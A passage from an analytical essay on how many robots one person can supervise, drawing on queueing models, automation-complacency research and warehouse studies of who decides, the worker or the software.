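The formula adds one to count the robot the supervisor is helping at that moment. The table applies the formula to the reported rates, assuming each failure takes two minutes of help. Two minutes is enough time to open a request, understand it, watch the robot carry out the answer and check the result.

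| Cycle and success rate | Failures per hour | Neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 seconds, 99% (Figure's target) | 0.43 | 140 minutes | 71 |
| 76 seconds, 98% (Xiaomi in July, if it kept the same pace) | 0.95 | 63 minutes | 32 |
| 76 seconds, 90.2% (Xiaomi in March) | 4.6 | 13 minutes | 7 |
| 60 seconds, 90% (close to Siemens's minimum) | 6 | 10 minutes | 6 |

Going from 90.2% to 99% may look like a modest improvement, but it raises the number of robots per person tenfold.

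*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out which mixed teams one person can manage. The shares of the person's attention that the robots need can't add up to more than 100%. A robot that fails 4.6 times an hour takes 13.4% of the person's time, about as much as nine or ten robots that fail 0.43 times an hour. Four robots on a new task could therefore take more than half of the person's attention, even if the rest of the fleet rarely needed help.

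Interaction time is difficult to measure directly because an observer can't see which robot a person is thinking about. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then calculated interaction effort from those.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that a person never rests, switches instantly between robots, and always finishes with one just as the next fails. Reported fan-outs range from well below one (two or three operators for a single robot) to between 12 and 16 robots per operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that a new model that gives more weight to the human side predicts fan-out more accurately than the usual models based on neglect time.

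### The queue

Real failures come at irregular intervals, so robots sometimes have to wait for help. Suppose one person looks after 50 robots. Each robot fails at random, an average of 0.43 times an hour, and a repair takes two minutes on average. The fleet has 21.4 failures an hour, which take 43 minutes to repair, so the person is busy 71% of the time.

In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and repair times, the average wait is

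wait = repair time × busy share / (1 − busy share),

which here is 2 × 0.71 / 0.29, or about five minutes. A robot is therefore out of action for seven minutes on average, although its repair takes only two.

This estimate is slightly too high because the model assumes all 50 robots are always running, but a stopped robot can't fail again. Correcting for that reduces the wait to just under four minutes. With 60 robots, it would be more than six minutes.

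A small change in the success rate matters much more. If it falls from 99% to 98%, the same 50 robots would fail 43 times an hour, but one person can clear only 30 failures an hour, so on average 15 robots are standing still. A new batch of slightly different brackets could cause that drop.

If each robot fails 4.6 times an hour, the same person can serve six robots, which together produce about 28 failures an hour. A seventh would raise the total to more than 32. Even with six, each robot spends about a quarter of its time waiting or under repair.

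It also matters how the help reaches the robot. If an attendant has to walk for a minute before each two-minute repair, 50 robots at 99% give her 64 minutes of work an hour. Remote assistants don't have to walk, and they can share their work. If two people serve 100 robots from one queue, the average wait falls from five minutes to about two, because one can take a request while the other is busy. A supplier can run a shared queue for several customers' sites. But an assistant who serves ten factories knows each of them less well, and may not recognise that a bracket belongs to a different car model.

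### When many robots fail together

The queue model assumes that robots fail independently of one another. This is often false for robots that share a model, a network or a parts supplier.

If a faulty update stops all 50 robots at once and one remote assistant spends two minutes resetting each, the average wait for help is 49 minutes and the last robot waits 98, assuming no robot fails again. In practice, a robot she resets will fail again within a few cycles, because a reset doesn't change the model. The right response is to restore the previous version across the fleet, which a remote assistant may not have the authority to do.

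Average failure rates hide this risk. Running day and night, the 50 robots have about 15,400 ordinary failures a month. One incident that stops all of them adds 50 failures, or 0.3%, so a supplier could truthfully report an almost unchanged failure rate for a month in which the whole line stopped.

A lost connection creates a similar backlog more slowly. After an hour without remote assistance, about 17 of the 50 robots will have failed and be waiting for help. The plant then needs people on site who know how to help the robots, but they may have had little practice if the remote team normally does this work.

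A plant can plan for its worst hour as well as its average one by keeping some spare staff and switching the line to manual work once a set number of robots have stopped. Grouping requests by cause also helps. If twenty requests all show the same misjudged bracket, an engineer has one problem to fix, but an assistant who answers them separately may not notice that they share a cause.

### Directing scarce attention

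When several robots need help, a person or a rule has to decide which one gets it first. In 2022, Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a family of methods for deciding this, called Fleet-DAgger. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a way of training a model in which an expert shows what to do in situations the model has got itself into, and these examples are added to the training data. Fleet-DAgger extends this to many robots helped by a smaller number of people.

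All the robots run copies of the same model. At each moment, the software gives every robot a priority and assigns the available people to the robots at the top of the list. In the version the researchers recommend, robots that have already broken a constraint, for instance by getting stuck or dropping an object, come first. Robots whose model is uncertain come next, and robots that seem unlikely to reach their goal come last. The software estimates uncertainty by training several slightly different models and measuring how much they disagree about the next movement. A person teleoperates or resets the chosen robot, and the system records what she does and uses it in the next round of training to improve the model on every robot.

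The researchers judged the methods by "return on human effort", roughly the fleet's performance divided by the amount of human help. In simulations with 100 robots, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. They also tried it on four real robot arms that pushed blocks, with two people helping remotely. The results show that the choice of which robot to help matters a great deal, but not that the method is ready for a factory, where two people for four arms would be far too many.

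The measure rewards saving human effort, so a method can score well even if it leaves a few robots without help for a long time. A plant would need an extra rule for urgent cases, such as a robot stuck in an aisle with a heavy load.

Sending a person to the robots with the highest uncertainty has the same weakness as relying on robots to ask for help, because both can miss a robot that is wrong but registers little uncertainty. If the slightly different models all learned from the same examples, they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement then puts the robot at the bottom of the list, where the person doesn't see it.

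Training the model on human interventions can reduce the operator's workload considerably. Xiaomi cut the failure rate at its nut station from 9.8% to 2% in four months, though it hasn't said how much of this came from human corrections. As interventions become rarer, each one may take longer, because the easy problems tend to disappear first. If failures become half as frequent but take twice as long to resolve, the operator is just as busy. The model can also learn an operator's bad habits. If a hurried operator always clears a jam by shaking the part loose, the whole fleet may learn to do the same.

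### Can one person supervise 50 robots?

Edwards writes that one person can supervise 50 or more robots at once by overseeing them at a high level and stepping in only when something unusual happens. Edwards adds that the need for help may fall over time, but "it never hits zero". Edwards is co-founder and chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems that work this way, and so has a commercial interest in both claims. The article gives no failure rates, times per intervention or waiting times to support them.

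The first claim is plausible for parcels. By Edwards's figures, specialised sorting robots make between 1,300 and nearly 3,000 picks an hour. Suppose a supervisor needs five seconds to mark the right parcel on a picture and is busy 71% of the time. She can then answer about 510 requests an hour. If she supervises fifty robots, each can request help with about one pick in 125 at 1,300 picks an hour, or one in 290 at 3,000. The robots would have to manage between 99.2% and 99.7% of picks alone, which is demanding but conceivable for a machine built for one job.

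The claim is much less certain for humanoids in factories. With two-minute repairs, one person could supervise 50 robots only if they succeeded about 99% of the time, all help was remote, and failures didn't coincide. Figure set a 99% target but hasn't published whether it met it. Xiaomi's 98% would allow about 30 robots per person, but only if the robots kept to the 76-second cycle. A 96% success rate on an 84-second cycle would allow 17. The only staffing ratio in the site evidence is one contractor for one Digit at Schaeffler, from early 2025.

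Shortening interventions would increase the number of robots one person can supervise faster than making the robots more reliable. If each intervention took 30 seconds, a person supervising 50 robots would be busy only 40% of the time, even if each robot failed 0.95 times an hour. So anyone offered a system with one supervisor for 50 robots should ask how long an average intervention takes and how many interventions need an attendant. The answers also determine the cost of supervision per robot.

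The second claim, that the need never reaches zero, is probably true of fleets, but we can learn little about jobs from it. Parts wear out, packaging changes, and somebody has to repair a broken forearm. Companies also tend to give a robot harder work once it has mastered the easy work. Xiaomi's robots reached 98% with nuts but 90% on the two newer tasks. Rare failures also become regular in a large fleet. If each robot fails once in 1,000 hours, a company with 1,000 robots still gets one call an hour on average.

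However, answering one call an hour takes only a small fraction of a person's time. If Xiaomi could repeat its improvement twice more, the robots would fail on fewer than one nut in 1,000, and one person could in theory serve almost 800 of them. Progress may not continue at that rate, since the last failures are usually the hardest to remove. But even if the need for human help never falls to zero, one person might still be able to supervise anywhere from five robots to 5,000.

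### Needing help and being under control

Robots that get stuck need people there to free them, but those people don't necessarily have a say in what the robots do next. At 4.6 failures an hour, an attendant resets the same robot about 37 times in an eight-hour shift, yet she has very little authority over it if she isn't allowed to change its task, slow it down or take it out of service.

A remote assistant also sees only the cases in which a robot asks for help, unless she chooses to look at other robots too. Fifty robots on an 84-second cycle complete more than 2,100 cycles an hour, and she deals with 21 of them, so she is normally out of the loop for the other 99%. A robot that neatly loads the wrong type of bracket all day never asks for help, so she doesn't learn of the error until the inspection station catches it. When a robot does ask, the software chooses which options to show her,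 so she should be able to reject all of them, stop the robot and give it a different instruction.

A robot that almost never needs help can still be under human control if someone checks its work and has the ability and authority to redirect it. Checking takes deliberate effort because no request for help prompts the supervisor to look, and staying attentive is harder when failures are rare.

Checks on robots that haven't requested help have to fit into the same working hour as repairs. The assistant with 50 robots has 17 minutes an hour left after repairs. If she spends a minute on each check, she can check the whole fleet about once every three hours. A plant that fills those 17 minutes by giving her another 20 robots gets more output from her, at least in theory, but she will then have time only for the robots that request help.

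## Whether a person who mostly watches can still judge

A supervisor of reliable robots spends most of a shift watching them work correctly. When something goes wrong, she has to notice, understand what has happened and choose what to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who distrust the operator automate all they can, and the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be the hardest tasks, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare her for them.

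### Attention, understanding and skill

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

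An operator who runs a process herself also keeps a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions she has already worked out. This picture takes time to build, so operators in manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. When the robot at the welding fixture stops, a supervisor who turns to it from another screen doesn't know that the latest batch of brackets has rough edges, as a worker who had just loaded 200 of them by hand would.

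Skill fades more slowly but is harder to restore. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but without practice will overshoot and correct like a beginner. People learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would not have. A factory that now puts its best loaders in charge of humanoids could face the same problem when those loaders retire.

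These losses matter most when a person has to take over quickly. Something is usually wrong by then, so the person needs more skill than usual and fewer other tasks. But many robots can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and considers people impressive problem solvers when they have time. Taking over from a loading arm that waits with its clamps open is therefore much easier than taking over an aircraft in flight. The losses matter more when a humanoid is stuck in an aisle with a heavy load, or when an error doesn't make the robot stop.

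### One failure in 23 hours

Suppose the robot at the fixture takes 84 seconds per cycle and succeeds in 99.9% of cycles. Its supervisor sees one failure in about 23 hours of running, or roughly one every three eight-hour shifts. The table compares this robot with a worse one and a better one. Its last column covers a rare kind of failure that makes up one in 20 of all failures, and assumes that the supervisor watches the robot for 40 hours a week.

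| Success rate | Average time between failures | Shifts without any failure | Average time between failures of the rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 hours | 3% | About a week |
| 99.9% | 23 hours | 71% | 12 weeks |
| 99.99% | 233 hours | 97% | More than two years |

At 99.9% reliability, the average gap between failures is 47 times as long as the half hour people can watch attentively, so the supervisor probably won't be looking closely when one happens. She may still respond well if something alerts her. But she deals with the rare kind of failure only about four times a year, which gives her little chance to learn from one case to the next, and making the robot ten times as reliable would cut that practice by nine tenths.

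If she watched 50 such robots, she would see a failure about every 28 minutes. She would get more practice, but she would have a fiftieth of the time for each robot and know less about what each one was doing.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists call it "automation complacency" when people check a system less once it seems to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a test of this with 40 people in a flight simulator, over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

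After about 20 minutes, people who had other work to do were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures if its reliability was constant. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The sessions were short and the failures much more frequent than one in 23 hours, so this doesn't show that a supervisor with one robot and nothing else to do would stay alert for a whole shift.

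*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports complacency about automation in both experts and beginners, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it. People also show automation bias: they follow a machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Telling supervisors to be careful, or adding a second person to watch the same screen, is therefore unlikely to help much.

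Other experiments examined situation awareness, which means perceiving the state of a system, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. In some runs they froze the simulation and asked the students what was going on, and in others they suddenly returned full control to the student for a minute at a time.

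The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer worked out strategies jointly, and they let the most boxes through when they had no help. An earlier experiment, in which an expert system helped with a navigation task, suggests why it matters who chooses. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide, most likely because they had been taking in information passively instead of acting on it.

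Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot didn't know the engine was failing until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a robot that regrips a bracket whenever the bracket slips can hide a worn gripper.

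The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes it. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine takes over more of a task, or later stages of it, such as choosing and acting. The researchers ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34). They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that people who take over can even be slower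 or less accurate than if they had never had the automation.

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although few of them measured that performance. A screen that highlights bent brackets but leaves the choice to the worker only analyses information, which is safer. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model chooses its own movements, so it crosses the boundary even when a person has approved its plan.

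### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

The participants in 14 of those 18 studies were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. At higher degrees of automation, the crews had better situation awareness and performed no worse after a failure.

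Wickens and colleagues object that a plant valve failed while the automation, which guided crews through their procedures, kept working. They see no reason why software that helps people manage faults should make them worse at it. They add that the test of awareness asked which readings mattered, not what they were, and that the crews' own ratings did point to more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. These objections are convincing, but they only remove a counterexample, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. The older experiments give a factory good reason to expect the problem, but they don't show how large it will be.

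Newer evidence on people who check an AI system's work comes mostly from software. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied users of software agents whose work sometimes contained errors with no visible sign. Users caught more of these errors immediately after a visible failure. One participant who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the next round. The advantage shrank when a correct result came between the failure and the hidden error. If robot supervisors react similarly, a failure will sharpen their attention only briefly, and a robot with a 99.9% success rate completes about 1,000 cycles between failures.

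For cobots, researchers have begun to measure these effects on the factory floor. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (2025) compares manual production units with units that use cobots. It treats operators' situation awareness and complacency as outcomes alongside productivity and reliability, because operators' experience of the work may indicate whether good output will last. A plant that measures only output could miss a decline in its operators' readiness until the robot fails.

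### Rotation and drills

Job rotation limits how long anyone watches at a stretch, but the evidence for it is indirect. If attention drops after 20 to 30 minutes, a supervisor who watches for two hours spends most of that time with reduced attention. Every change also brings in someone who doesn't know the current state of the line, so the incoming supervisor should overlap with the outgoing one.

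Rotating workers through manual work probably does more for their skill. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Half an hour of loading at 84 seconds a cycle gives a worker about 21 cycles of practice, and she may notice that the new brackets catch on a pin. Loading by hand doesn't teach her to work out why a robot has failed, so she also needs drills.

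In a drill, a trainer might slip a bent bracket into the rack or show the supervisor a recording of the robot loading the wrong part. If the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, planting one fault per shift would raise the number she deals with from about one every three shifts to about four every three shifts. The plant would also learn what share of the planted faults she catches, which is the most direct measure of her readiness. The planted part must not be able to hurt anyone or reach a customer if she misses it.

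Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted part avoids this problem because the robot stays as reliable as before. But if the findings on software agents carry over, drills will keep people practised without keeping them alert for long. Drills may also teach people to recognise particular errors, as in the studies that Sterz and colleagues cite, even though general instructions do not prevent automation bias.

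Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions, such as catching a moving robot during teleoperation. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated, so training also has to include general problem-solving. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow procedures and then rely on their intelligence to handle whatever the procedures don't cover. Operators of the most successful automated systems may also need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

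### Alarms and displays

An alarm should be audible, because the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, and should make clear what she has to decide. "Left bracket not seated after two tries; clamps open; inspect the part or set it aside" is more useful than a red light and an error code. If dozens of lights flash at once, she has to find the cause before she can deal with it.

Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor for unusual changes while they still have the process under control. A loading robot could, for example, trigger an alarm when second attempts rise from one in 200 cycles to one in 20, even if every bracket ends up in the right place. The supervisor could then have someone inspect the gripper before it fails.

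Showing people what the automation is doing helps in some cases. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found the expected benefits in experiments where individual components were automated. It didn't find them when the automation took over the steps of a procedure, which is closer to what a robot with a planner does. A plant should therefore test such displays with its own supervisors before relying on them. Bainbridge suspects that people remember less about a process when the screen presents it so well that they don't have to think.

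### Work that needs a decision

Giving a supervisor more to do can distract her from monitoring, as other tasks did for participants in the flight simulator experiment. Extra work helps most if it makes her use information about the robots she is monitoring. For example, she could inspect doubtful parts, set the order of the batches, or decide how the robot should handle a new kind of bracket. Ticking a box every ten minutes would probably be no better than keeping a log.

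The box-clearing experiment and the meta-analysis both support leaving some choices to people while the machine carries them out. But the person's decision has to affect what the machine does. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A supervisor who repeats a choice the robot has already made correctly 10,000 times will soon see it as a formality.

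How interesting the work is also affects whether people want to keep the job. Bainbridge considers pure monitoring one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### Sensing how busy or tired someone is

Some researchers want the workplace to detect when a person can't cope or has stopped paying attention. In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed ten people assembling a gearbox with a robot arm. Their software used head direction and hand movements to estimate whether each person was attending to the assembly, the stored parts, the instructions or the robot. It also registered hesitation. The results correlated with heart signals in seven of the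 nine participants with complete data. The researchers present the results as a behavioural stand-in for workload, not a direct measure.

That system looks for people with too much to do, whereas a supervisor of reliable robots often has too little. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* is closer to her situation. It looks for separate signs in people's eye movements that they have disengaged from a supervisory task or become less vigilant. But looking at the screen doesn't prove that she has understood what it shows.

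The technology isn't ready to decide who should work where. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, surveyed the field and found no reliable way to assess mental workload across different workplaces, and no published, validated system that combines live sensing, changes to people's tasks and feedback from workers. In one factory, a network of wearable sensors predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers, but models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others.

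Such sensing also intrudes on workers' privacy, because it can create a continuous record of where a worker looks, when she hesitates and perhaps how fast her heart beats. If managers can use the record to judge her, she has a reason to look attentive, which makes the measurements less accurate. A plant can reduce the intrusion by processing the images on the spot, deleting them and showing the result only to her. Because the measurements are so uncertain, it makes sense to try better alarms and better jobs first.

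### When the robot doesn't know it is wrong

Supervisors might not need to be vigilant if robots reliably detected their own failures and signalled for help. People could then do other work until they were called. This is a good solution for the failures that a robot does detect. Bainbridge herself recommends leaving the detection of rare events to automatic alarms, and a robot that waits in a stable posture gives a person time to work out what is happening.

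Researchers are working on robots that learn when to ask a person for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot that was exploring outdoors. When an alert came, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, marked a point on a map for it to walk to. Between alerts, they checked images of objects it had detected. The researchers had first let the robot run alone to see where it had trouble, for instance in narrow passages. Such test runs can reveal many of the situations in which a robot should ask for help, but not those that don't occur during the tests.

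Relying on the robot to report problems fails when the robot makes an error it doesn't detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how AI models given a narrow task leave out hazards they could otherwise report. A model that would mention an oil leak when describing the workcell might fail to report it while loading brackets. A supervisor who trusts the model would then struggle to notice the omission.

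Training a robot on the cases where it asked for help can make silent errors a larger share of the total. Suppose a robot fails ten times in 10,000 cycles, asks for help with nine of the failures and doesn't notice the tenth. Engineers train the model on those nine cases and eliminate eight of them. The success rate rises from 99.9% to 99.98%, and the supervisor now gets one request every 233 hours. But half of the remaining failures are silent, and her experience with the robot gives her less reason to look for them.

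A person supervising robots can look for their mistakes with spot checks, which don't require constant attention. If she checks 20 of the 2,100 or so cycles that 50 robots complete in an hour, spread evenly over the fleet, then within a few hours she would find a robot that keeps making the same mistake. But she would catch fewer than one in 100 isolated mistakes, so a contact sensor or an inspection station has to catch those. She also has to be able to recognise a wrong bracket, which is a good reason to have her load some by hand.

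## Who decides on the floor: worker, robot or software

A supervisor who recognises a wrong bracket can correct the robot only if she has the authority to do so. The phrase "human in the loop" can leave this unclear because it covers two different jobs. One is directing robots by setting their tasks, changing priorities and taking machines out of service. The other is carrying out tasks that software assigns, while the robots wait for the person to finish.

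Many warehouse pickers, who collect the goods for customers' orders, get their tasks from software. A robot may be unable to leave until the picker confirms on a screen that she has taken the right item, so she is in the loop by the strict definition. But she is only reporting that she has followed an instruction, not approving where the robot goes next. Her job resembles level 4 on the scale of automation, where the computer suggests one option and a person carries it out, except that a person at level 4 can turn the suggestion down.

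### One order through a warehouse

Suppose a customer orders a mug and a phone charger from a warehouse where wheeled robots carry shelves to people. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes one such site, a fulfilment centre in Kent that uses robots called Hercules. In a typical arrangement, software decides when to start the order and sends a robot to bring the right shelf to a picking station, where a screen or a light shows the picker what to take. She takes the mug and confirms the pick, and the next shelf moves up. A packer then puts both items in a box.

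| Decision | Who usually makes it | What the worker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of orders | Software | Nothing |
| Robot's route | Software | Nothing |
| Pace | Software, through targets and the arrival of shelves | Her own speed, within the target |
| Item and quantity | Software, from the customer's order | She can report an item as missing or damaged |
| Box | Software at some sites, the packer at others | She may be able to take another box |
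| Exceptions, such as a cracked mug | The worker notices, and a rule or a manager settles what happens | Whatever the rule allows |
| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach a button | She can halt the robot but not redirect it |

Companies divide these decisions differently. *AI Can Improve How Humans and Robots Work*, written by researchers at an MIT supply-chain laboratory for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes warehouses of the Chinese retailer JD.com, where people choose the box and filling material and robotic arms then seal and label the parcel. In Amazon's centres, the software adjusts the robots' movements to how fast people pick. This keeps slow pickers from being overwhelmed, but fast pickers get more shelves instead of longer pauses.

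Workers have the least say over normal orders and the most over abnormal ones. If robots and software get better at handling these exceptions, workers will have fewer decisions to make unless the company gives them others.

### Letting a robot hand out the tasks

People don't always want more say in how tasks are assigned. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 volunteers work with a mobile robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight kits of parts for a Lego model. Each participant worked under three arrangements: the robot allocated all the tasks, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest, or the participant allocated everything. In all three, the robot's scheduling algorithm set the order of the tasks.

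| Who allocated the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Participant chose her own, robot did the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. One participant called comparing times for three team members "a headache". Another objected that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

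When participants were in charge, planning took up more than four fifths of the extra time. They planned on paper without a chance to practise, so experience would probably narrow the gap. The difference in assembly time, 62 seconds or 12%, is a better measure of how much worse their plans were. Participants who could choose also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them.

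The task suited an algorithm unusually well. The researchers had timed each person beforehand, no parts went missing, and nobody's job depended on the result. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which experienced operators used rules of thumb to produce better plans than optimisation software. The volunteers were recruited around a university and spent only about 15 minutes on each trial, too short a time to show how they would feel after a year.

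Participants may have been enthusiastic partly because the robot could plan at all. In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot and pretended to work out the schedule, while the experimenters secretly used the same algorithm. Participants' ratings of the team then depended much less on who had authority.

Several participants suggested that the robot assign the work but that a person be able to override it, for instance if she became bored or overwhelmed. The experiment didn't include this arrangement. It would keep most of the time saved on planning and let her correct a bad assignment.

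### Leading a robot or following it

In collaborative order picking, a person and a robot walk the aisles together. The person takes items from the shelves and the robot carries them. *In control or under control* (2026), by Alexandros Pasparakis, Jelle de Vries and René de Koster, reports an experiment from 2021 that compared pickers who walked ahead of the robot with pickers who walked behind it. Pickers who led were 8.3% more productive, while those who followed made 0.66 fewer errors per 20 minutes.

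According to MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024), de Koster and a colleague attribute the higher output to people being more motivated when they have some choice. The Rotterdam School of Management, where the team did this research, reports that the difference also depends on the picker's personality.

*The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle* (Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that found a different pattern for errors. The experiment randomly assigned 352 Dutch logistics trainees to lead or follow a robot while picking either 77 or 231 products. The table gives the share of correct picks.

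| Workload | Followed the robot | Led the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 77 products | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| 231 products | 81.3% | 92.5% |

Under the light workload, it made little difference whether the trainee or the robot led. Under the heavy workload, trainees who followed the robot made about two and a half times as many errors as those who led it. Those who followed were also more bored at both workloads. Most of the trainees had never worked with such a robot, so experienced pickers might do better at following one.

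"Leading" gave the trainees less authority than the word suggests. The researchers told them that the robot was following their movements, but its route, speed and stops were programmed and were the same for both groups. Nobody could change the order of the picks or take a shortcut. Leaders had a phone on their arm that showed the next order as well as the current one, so they could look ahead, while followers read their orders from a tablet on the back of the robot. The leaders' better accuracy may therefore come from earlier information as much as from a sense of control. A company could give followers the same information without changing who leads.

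*Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers* (Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster, 2023) found that working with a robot raised job satisfaction whether people led the robot or followed it, and raised it more when they followed. Following also improved their self-esteem. Together with the Lego experiment, this is fair evidence that many people are happy to hand over routine planning, at least for a while. We can infer little from it about whether they would accept being unable to take that planning back.

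Since people differ, a robot could let each worker choose whether to lead or follow. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) proposes a more automatic approach, in which the robot monitors a person's preferences and performance and gradually adjusts who leads. But a worker who has a slow morning might then lose the lead without asking to. A manual switch would be simpler and would leave the choice with her.

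### When packers ignore the instructions

In the laboratory studies, researchers fixed what people could decide, but workers in real warehouses sometimes make decisions they weren't given. At the Chinese company Alibaba, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

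The researchers distinguish two reasons why packers don't use the box the algorithm chose. Sometimes a packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, she may see that a jacket will squash into a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. At other times the instruction is too complicated to carry out exactly, or she prefers not to try. Fitting six items into a box with almost no spare room is hard to work out, so she may use a larger box instead.

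According to lecture slides published by the Dutch logistics institute Dinalog, packing took about 50% longer on average when packers switched boxes, and roughly three quarters of the switches were to a larger box. Switching may not have caused the whole delay, because packers are most likely to switch when a package is difficult, and difficult packages take longer anyway.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages Alibaba's packers would move to a larger box. They had the algorithm adjust its instructions for those packages in advance, instead of forbidding packers to switch. They then assigned orders at random to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

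Packers improved results by departing from the algorithm's instructions. Some of their choices were better than the algorithm's, and the record of all their departures helped the company write instructions that people could follow. Even with the new algorithm, packers switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so their judgement was still needed.

A similar pattern appears when managers override software. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes research at a large retailer whose managers could override computer forecasts. Their changes helped when there was little past data or uncertainty was high, but did harm when the managers were under pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. An override is most likely to help when the person has information that the software lacks and nothing to gain from a worse answer.

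### Amazon's software and its managers

Amazon uses software to direct people as well as robots. BloombergQuint reports that Amazon's algorithms assign warehouse workers their tasks, set their productivity targets and flag those who miss them. Amazon says most processes in its facilities allow human oversight or intervention. A former Amazon engineering executive says the company noticed that bosses sometimes became little more than "faces behind laptops".

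In 2026, Amazon began testing Full Facility Load Balancing, software that does part of managers' work. It checks about every three minutes whether each area has the right number of people, and recommends moving workers from quiet areas to busy ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), internal documents seen by Business Insider projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls these figures inaccurate and says they come from hypothetical models.

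Many managers didn't follow the recommendations, and some asked engineers to switch the automatic controls off. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), they complained that the software overreacted to short lulls, pulled people out of urgent areas, and left packages circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was better at a physical job than a small 67-year-old woman.

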